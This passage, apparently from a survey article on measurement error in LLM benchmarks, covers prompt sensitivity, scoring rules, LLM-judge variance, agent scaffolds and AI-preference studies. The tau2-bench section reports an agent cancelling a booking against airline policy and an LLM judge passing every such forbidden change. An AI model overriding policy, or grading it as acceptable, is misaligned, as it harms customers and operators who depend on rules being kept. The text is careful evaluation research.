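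A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between neighbours was enough to count as a change. After mild edits, such as extra spaces around punctuation, the rankings still correlated with the originals at about 0.9. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

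Romanou and colleagues found that edits accounted for about half of the variance in most open models' answers, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial models. They calculated this share separately for each model, from how often its answer to the same question switched between right and wrong. They ran each version once, so the share includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the edits' effect.

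A prompt can account for much of the variance in single answers, but it has a large effect on the benchmark score only when it pushes many answers in the same direction. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, so the variance of its single answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and half of that comes from the prompt. If each question reacts to the prompt independently, the standard error from the prompt alone on a 1,000-question benchmark is √(0.08/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points.

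### Scoring the answer

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions under 12 prompt templates and scored the results both automatically and with an LLM judge that had the correct answer. For each scoring method, they calculated the average correlation between the model rankings that different templates produced.

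| Benchmark | Models | Automatic scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of rigid scoring. Their MATH results support this, because the automatic scorer for MATH recognises equivalent expressions and does as well as the judge. The first three rows are harder to interpret because the automatic method compared the probabilities of the options while the judge read written answers, so both the answer format and the grader changed.

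Some sensitivity to the template also remained on difficult questions. When people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same mark on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. When an LLM judge graded the answers, GPQA Diamond rankings from different templates still correlated at only 0.50.

Scoring a model's saved outputs in different ways isolates the effect of the scoring code. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with three rules for extracting answers and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. Because the outputs were identical, the whole 36-point gap came from the extraction rules.

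Changing from option probabilities to written answers can also reverse a comparison between current models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports these scores on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test:

| Model | Option probabilities | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

Gemma-4 leads by 27 points under one method and trails by 40 under the other. An evaluator would need to read the written answers to tell whether Gemma-4 gave wrong answers or the scoring code failed to recognise right ones.

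Other changes of format alter what the test measures, so fixing the code would not make the scores agree. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple choice could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro et al., 2026) turned each question and its options into plain statements and checked which statement a model assigned the highest probability. Across 95 models, accuracy on this test stayed fairly stable as models got larger, while accuracy on ordinary prompted questions rose sharply. A researcher using the same questions and answers could therefore reach different conclusions about the benefits of size, depending on the format.

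The marking rule can also change which construct a benchmark measures. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) used six marking schemes from educational testing. The schemes reward abilities such as eliminating wrong options or abstaining when unsure. They changed the ranking of 31 models more than rewording the prompt did, and predicted users' preferences between models better than plain accuracy did.

### Two benchmarks with different sources of error

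These comparisons show that particular choices can matter a great deal, but an evaluator with a limited budget needs to know which matter most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses generalizability theory to compare them. One analysis covered AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the research. Four models answered 36 test prompts, giving 141 responses after exclusions. Three LLM judges marked each response as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the judging instructions. The other analysis tested three models on 200 MMLU questions under four prompt wordings, using an answer key instead of a judge.

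| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Judge | 43.8% | no judge |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | no judge |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | no judge |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | 2.7%, including interactions |
| Tested model | counted within items | 6.7% |
| Item × tested model | counted within items | 10.5% |

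The two profiles differ partly because the grading tasks differ. MMLU has an answer key, so no grader has to decide how strict to be, and its questions vary greatly in difficulty. On AILuminate, 94% of the responses are safe, and most of them are easy to classify. The variance comes mainly from the few borderline responses, where judges disagree about whether a refusal is adequate, so a strict judge and a lenient judge can give the same model noticeably different safety scores.

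The percentages also depend on the numbers of items and judges, because they are shares of the error in the average score, not of the variance in single marks. Averaging divides the variance from items by 141 but the variance from judges only by three. A test with 20 items and ten judges would have different percentages even if the variances in single marks were the same.

The wording of a judge's instructions matters even though its average effect is only 0.5%, because the interaction between wording and judge accounts for 12.4%. An instruction that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, and these effects cancel when averaged across judges. They don't cancel for an evaluator who uses only one judge.

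The 2.7% for MMLU depends on which prompts Messing counted as acceptable. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four included prompts. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which had no instruction to answer with a letter, because the harness cut off many responses that ran too long. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the prompt is reasonable if the claim is about knowledge, but evaluators do sometimes make this kind of mistake. The 2.7% figure describes careful implementations and doesn't show how much published MMLU scores vary.

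Messing used the variance components to compare possible designs for AILuminate. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. For MMLU, adding new questions was the best use of extra calls. Once the available questions ran out, spreading the remaining calls over several prompts roughly halved the error compared with using one.

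The 43.8% is imprecise because the variance was estimated from only three judges. When any one judge was left out, the combined share of the three judge terms was still between 68% and 83%, so a single unusual judge is unlikely to explain the result.

Other studies also found that prompt effects depend on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to their interaction. The judge's share was 44% for summaries and 0.6% for translations. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that a change in prompt format could have opposite effects on hard questions, depending on which model was judging and which had written the answer. In a small test of ten questions and two judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

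The layout of the answer being judged can also affect its score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. On most of the benchmarks, changes in spacing and indentation affected the judges more than paraphrasing did. The study used only 10 to 16 examples per benchmark, too few to rank the judges with confidence.

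### Why intervals fail more often in larger samples

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a pass rate is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × *s*/√*N*,

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *s* is the standard deviation of the marks and *N* is the number of items. The interval gets narrower as items are added. But if the evaluator used one judge, its centre approaches the pass rate according to that judge, which may differ from the average over all acceptable judges.

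Suppose the judge is 3 points more lenient than average, and *s* is 0.5. The table shows how often the interval would include the average over judges, which should happen 95% of the time.

| Items | Margin of error | Intervals that include the average over judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 91% |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 78% |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | 15% |

With 100 items, the margin of error is wide enough to hide the judge's leniency, but with 2,500 the margin narrows and the evaluator reports a precise figure that is almost always wrong for the broader claim.

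Messing had three LLM judges score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Each judge scored every comparison under five prompts. Ordinary confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations only 78% of the time. Intervals that also accounted for the variance from judges and prompts contained that average at least 95% of the time.

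Averaging across judges can't remove a bias they all share, but here it raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly.

Averaging over judges and prompts also makes the leaderboard harder to game. Messing projects that, on a leaderboard with a typical number of votes, a developer who privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best can expect to gain about 41 rating points from chance with one judge and one prompt. With three judges and five prompts, the expected gain is 7 points.

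### Rankings that agree while levels do not

Whether several judges are enough depends on how people will use the scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which executives answer financial analysts' questions. The models received the same instructions and rated 13 features, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The transcripts are the objects of measurement, and the models are a facet, like judges of benchmark answers.

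On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. Consistent differences between models count as error for score levels but not for rankings, so the coefficients for levels are lower. The table gives both kinds of coefficient for scores averaged over all seven models.

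| Feature | Rankings (Eρ²) | Levels (Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of specific words | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 13 features | 0.84 | 0.72 |

A researcher could use the seven-model average uncertainty score to rank calls, but not to apply a cut-off such as 0.6 or to compare scores with a study that used different models. Individual models agreed much less than one would expect from the averages. Across the 13 features, the rankings from any two models correlated at only 0.52 on average.

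The models were very bad at estimating transcript length, which they needed to calculate the last feature in the table. That feature should have been the easiest, because the instructions defined which words to count and how to turn the count into a share. Some models put the length at about a tenth of the true word count, and another put it at more than twice the true count. Using the correct word count raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Evaluators can avoid this error by doing the arithmetic in ordinary code.

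Disagreement about what the construct includes is harder to fix. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs on a call, one model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 because of the tariffs. Another model also mentioned the tariff discussion but gave a score of zero, because it didn't count tariffs as a political risk.

### When the instrument decides most of the result

This kind of disagreement is a particular problem for attributes that have no answer key. Some researchers studying whether AI systems could have welfare ask language models about their preferences, for example about being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Published findings conflict, but the studies used different models, outcomes and questions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument, meaning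 the question format.

Eight models considered 15 outcomes through five instruments, with five repetitions of each. One instrument asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict its own choice. Two offered points at an increasing cost, described either in numbers or in words, to find where the model would stop. The last asked directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. Hung put the scores on a common scale and estimated these components:

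| Component | Value | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | Differences between models' preferences that hold across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | Differences between models' preferences that change with the instrument |
| Residual | 0.3279 | Variation between repetitions |

The instrument-dependent share of the differences between models is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%. Preferences that all the models have in common are not part of this calculation. The generalizability coefficient for a model's set of preferences, with five instruments and five repetitions, is

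0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had the same preferences on every instrument. The estimated share averaged 28% in the simulations and never exceeded 44%, so noise is unlikely to explain the observed 87.6%. Removing any one instrument or model from the real data left the share at 78% or more.

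The exact numbers are less certain. The work came from a short research sprint in August 2026, and the main analysis covers only five of the eight models. Claude, Llama and Hermes (a model built on Llama) were excluded because too many of their answers could not be scored. Claude often refused or gave unusable answers, and many of Hermes's responses ran past the length limit. Models that refuse to answer might have shown a different pattern.

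The estimate of 38 also assumes that new instruments would resemble a random sample from the same universe as the first five. The correlations between instruments make this doubtful. Choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, so they were almost the same instrument, and the numerical and verbal versions of the points task correlated at 0.86. But choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical version and −0.29 with the verbal one. Adding 33 more choice questions would do little to resolve this disagreement. If the instruments measure different attributes, the average of even 38 varied ones would be stable but have no clear meaning.

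A few preferences were much more consistent. The coefficient for human oversight alone was 0.89. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated difference between models was zero. These instruments detected no stable difference between the models on those outcomes, but this doesn't show that the models are indifferent to deletion.

### Graders that measure different things

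Evaluators of agents face a similar choice between averaging graders and reporting them separately. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, where an agent can change airline bookings or shop orders. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. An LLM judge read the conversation without seeing the correct result. A third grader, a simple rule, checked whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent had made one.

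When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, the judge passed 929. In one of them, a customer asked the agent to cancel a flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely. The judge passed the conversation, but the benchmark failed it because the booking had been cancelled.

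Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations for three separate properties to find out what each grader detected. The table shows how often each grader agreed with these labels, with the rates weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Grader | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
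| LLM judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Simple rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |

People confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed all of them, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule marked them all as failures. But the rule checks only whether a change happened, so it missed 25 cases in which the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

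Im interprets the graders as separate instruments for different properties. This fits the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule well, because their code shows exactly what each checks. For the judge, the human labels also support a simpler explanation, that it was too lenient. It was not significantly better than the other graders on any of the three properties. Either way, averaging the judge's verdicts with the benchmark's would hide forbidden changes, and rerunning the judge would only repeat its first verdict.

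The judges that worked well for Hua and colleagues were given the correct answer, which may explain much of the contrast. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im gave it the company's policy, it caught all 11 but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct.

None of the three graders was good at checking whether the agent had followed the policy. Always answering "yes" would have matched the human labels 69% of the time, more often than any of them did. Even after meeting to agree on the criteria, the two human labelers disagreed on about a quarter of the conversations, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Adding more LLM judges would not settle these cases, because the evaluators first need to define more exactly what following the policy means.

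## How much the agent scaffold changes scores

Agent evaluators choose a scaffold as well as a prompt and a grader, and the choice of scaffold can change the score by tens of points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) gives examples from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for such repairs, but only 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either scaffold. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the gap between it and the other two models depended on the scaffold.

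These scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a Princeton research group runs to compare agents under standard conditions. HAL tests many models in more than one scaffold, so its data can show how often switching scaffolds changes the models' ranking.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Michael Hardy, Ruhana Azam and colleagues, analyses 29,923 HAL runs, each a pass or fail on one task. The runs cover 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting separately), 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks of work such as web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. The paper fits the Bayesian logistic model described earlier to each benchmark, with tasks as the items (*i*) and scaffolds (*s*) in place of implementations. Chance in a single result has a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.29) on the log-odds scale, and this term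 also absorbs the three-way interaction. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, the average estimates divide the variance as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 0.277 |
| Scaffold | 0.260 |
| Model | 0.142 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.130 |
| Model × task | 0.059 |
| Task × scaffold | 0.026 |
| Remainder | 0.106 |

For ranking complete systems, the variance from the model, the scaffold and their interaction all counts as signal and totals 0.532. The relevant error variance all involves tasks, and averaging over 50 tasks shrinks it from 0.191 to 0.004, so the coefficient is 0.99.

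For ranking the models themselves, only 0.142 counts as signal. With runs in one scaffold, the coefficient is

0.142 / (0.142 + 0.130 + 0.165/50) = 0.52.

The published figure is 0.54, because the researchers calculated the coefficient for many plausible sets of components and took the median.

They also introduced inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both use the same *n*<sub>i</sub> tasks:

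ρ = (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>mi</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>) / (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>mi</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>ms</sub> + σ²<sub>mis,e</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>).

This works like agreement between two raters. The model × task term appears in the numerator because a model that happens to suit these tasks tends to do well with both scaffolds. The model × scaffold term appears only in the denominator, so a large interaction lowers the agreement.

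The table gives the published coefficients for all nine benchmarks. The last column is the limit for ranking models if each benchmark had infinitely many tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
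| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for ranking models range from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the model-ranking coefficients by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

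Adding scaffolds would help more than adding tasks. The published variance shares reproduce the coefficients for ranking models when each model runs in a single scaffold. They also imply that reaching a coefficient of 0.75 would take three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini and about 17 on Online-Mind2Web, even with unlimited tasks.

A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score. When the researchers analysed all nine benchmarks together, they estimated an 84% probability that task-specific differences are larger between scaffolds than between models. An agent could therefore score 50% in each of two scaffolds while solving quite different tasks. A company that needs an agent for one kind of task would learn little from the totals about which scaffold to choose.

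### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

People often use agent leaderboards to find out which model is the best agent in general, a claim that covers other benchmarks as well as other scaffolds. The joint analysis estimates how much a model's advantage depends on each. On the log-odds scale, the variance between models is 0.61. The interaction between model and benchmark adds 0.27 of error, the interaction between model and scaffold 0.13, and the three-way interaction 0.30. With one benchmark and one scaffold, the coefficient therefore cannot exceed

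0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.13) = 0.46,

however many tasks the benchmark has. With nine benchmarks, the first and third of these errors shrink to a ninth of their size, and the limit rises to 0.76. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects an increase from 0.44 to 0.75 when an evaluator spreads the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one.

Spreading tasks across benchmarks could also save money. Running the full set of benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a coefficient of 0.71. When the researchers repeatedly drew 15 tasks from each benchmark, the resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, but the top model was the same in only 83% of the draws.

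They repeated the analysis on the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. Nine models attempted these tasks in four scaffolds. The analysis required at least three tasks per benchmark, and only 13 benchmarks had that many. The same pattern appeared, but the index's builders chose its tasks for difficulty and quality, so the tasks are not a random sample of each benchmark.

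The gain depends on which benchmarks are pooled. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, mainly because of results from one scaffold designed for that benchmark. An evaluator who added nine benchmarks that barely separate the models would not get the projected gain.

To check their estimates of each model's general level, the researchers compared them with model rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The estimates agreed with those rankings better than simple average scores did, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.46. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was clearly larger than chance would produce. The check supports the method but does not show that a single general ability underlies agent performance.

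### What two or three scaffolds can support

Each of these nine benchmarks has two or three scaffolds, but many models ran in only one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, has 14 model-scaffold combinations for 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 26 combinations for 24 models. Even hundreds of tasks can't make up for the lack of comparisons between scaffolds on the same model.

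*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports variance shares for USACO from several methods, and they differ widely. An ordinary linear model assigns no variance to the interaction between LLM and scaffold, which implies a coefficient of about 0.98 for ranking LLMs. A logistic model without priors assigns no variance to the LLMs, which implies a coefficient of zero. The Bayesian model gives 0.375. Only one LLM was run in both scaffolds, so the data provide very little information for choosing between these estimates, and the result depends heavily on the method and the prior.

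There is reasonable evidence that the scaffolds agree more on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web, because the 95% intervals for inter-scaffold reliability don't overlap (0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web). The exact values for benchmarks in the middle of the range are much less certain. The contrast between ranking systems and ranking models is fairly secure, because fixing the scaffold removes a source of error whatever its size.

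The sample of scaffolds is also a problem. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one or two built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The scaffolds are structurally different rather than interchangeable, in the sense used earlier for methods. A coefficient that treats them as random draws describes scaffolds in general only if future scaffolds differ in similar ways. An evaluator choosing among several general-purpose scaffolds may find that model rankings change less often than these figures suggest.

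The coefficients also describe log-odds, not the percentages on a leaderboard. The difference matters most when scores are close to zero. Every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks on SciCode, and the benchmark's reliability is lower when the researchers analyse percentages directly. They conclude that none of the nine benchmarks has enough signal to support claims about score levels, and several have dependability coefficients near zero.

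### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue for a stronger claim: on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold (which they call a "harness") often causes at least as much variance in scores as the choice of model. A model's only input is the text that the scaffold puts in its prompt. It has no memory between steps unless the scaffold supplies it, and no information about a failed command unless the scaffold reports the failure. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its chance to correct them still depends on the scaffold. This is a good reason to expect scaffolds to matter more as tasks get longer, but it doesn't show how much they matter compared with models.

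The most prominent figures in Zhang and colleagues' argument concern SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, the benchmark's standard scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point range among six leading models in SEAL, which scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard page that the company Morph published in March 2026 for both Opus scores, not the reports of the original runs.

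Even if both scores are accurate, the comparison is biased towards the thesis. Comparing only six leading models guarantees that their scores will be close together, while the scaffold comparison pairs a model with software from its own developer. Other examples have a similar bias. Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in a scaffold by its developer, xAI. GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on a test of command-line work after an automated search for a better scaffold. These gains show how much scores can rise when someone has worked to improve the scaffold, and the difference between two ordinary scaffolds may be smaller.

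Adding a search tool called WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. An almost equal gain for every model is a main effect of the tool, so this example is weak evidence for an interaction between model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say that the tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but if both gained within that range, a reversal is possible only if they were at most 0.1 points apart without the tool.

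Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment because public scores can't show which part of a scaffold makes the difference. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt and passed on raw error messages. The improved scaffold summarised older steps, retrieved relevant ones, and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step, looked for repeated actions, and could return to an earlier state. All three allowed 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

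| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points for every model, while models using the same scaffold differed by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Better scaffolds did not always use more compute. With GPT-5.4, the improved scaffold used about half as many tokens as the minimal one.

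The experiment shows that the choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice among these three models, but the ratio of 7.8 is largely a result of the design. The researchers picked models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard, and scaffolds that differed in memory, error handling and checking. If GLM-5.1 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the ratio would have been about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to comparable models and don't claim that 7.8 is typical. Still, the more narrowly someone defines "comparable", the closer the thesis comes to being true by definition.

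The mean-square method described earlier gives a variance of about 24 squared points for the scaffold, about 4 for the interaction (including chance), and a negative estimate for the models, which is treated as zero. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that any of the three models is better overall. The interaction's standard deviation is about 2 points, which is enough to reorder models this close together.

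Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt out of 200. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold never differed by more than a point, so rerunning the experiment on the same tasks would probably give similar scores. But a different set of 100 tasks might give a different ranking.

The HAL data offer a broader test because they include models of very different ability. In the joint analysis, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale is 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds. But the 95% interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so either standard deviation is about equally likely to be the larger one. This is enough evidence to reject a comparison between two models with undisclosed scaffolds, but not to establish that scaffolds usually matter more than models.

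### A scaffold that removed the answer options

A scaffold can also change the question the model answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested this with six models on four safety benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a combined test of whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the items directly and in three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

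| Condition | How it works | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons and may use simple tools, in a loop | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the item into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

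The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the overall rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The ReAct result is limited evidence about agents that rely on tools, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had logs. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

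Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before the model answered the sub-questions. Gringras recorded the text of 723 calls inside this scaffold. Half of the 150 inputs to the splitting step contained markers of answer options, but at each of the three positions where the model answered sub-questions, at most five inputs did. The final call included the complete item again.

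In the BBQ item about Maria and John, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A sub-question might ask only which of them is stronger, without offering that answer. If the reply is "John", the final call receives the correct option along with an intermediate result that points to the wrong one. On ambiguous BBQ items, map-reduce raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers from 2.7% to 28.9%.

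To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them, and ran five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
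| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options therefore explains much of the drop in scores for most of these models, though the added instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning is not the cause. A small comparison with another map-reduce implementation also suggests that losing the options matters. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's version but only 4 in a version from the LangChain software library, which showed the original question at every step. Knowing that a scaffold uses map-reduce is therefore not enough to predict its effect on scores.

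The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the prompts told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The strongest lowered it for all six, by 2.3 to 22 points, largely because models began to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. An evaluator who looked only at ambiguous items could mistake this extra caution for less bias.

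Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the evaluation software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

### What the answer format does on its own

After seeing the map-reduce result, Gringras ran a separate experiment on answer formats. Five models answered 220 items both as multiple choice and as open-ended questions. Two of the five benchmarks, factual recall and MMLU, do not measure safety and served as comparisons.

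| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on factual recall. One likely reason is that the options give the model information. In the sycophancy test, one option agrees with the user, and seeing it could make the model more likely to agree. On MMLU, the options include the correct answer, which is easier to recognise than to produce. Gringras didn't test these explanations separately. A script extracted the multiple-choice letters, while an LLM judge marked the open-ended answers, so the differences reflect the combined effect of format and grader.

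The effect also varied between models. On sycophancy, switching from multiple choice to the open-ended format raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.1% to 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 42.1% to 75.0%, which moved Opus into first place ahead of GPT-5.2.

The effects of question format and map-reduce can't simply be added together. Open-ended questions raised TruthfulQA scores by 5.7 points, whereas map-reduce, which often turns multiple-choice items into open-ended sub-questions, lowered them by 19.3. The judge marked the open answer directly in the format experiment, but under map-reduce the model had to turn several partial answers back into a letter choice.

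The scoring method could also have changed other conclusions. Gringras used an LLM judge to decide whether a model had refused a request, and compared it with a simpler program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Relying on the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### How 0.5% of the variance can hide large effects

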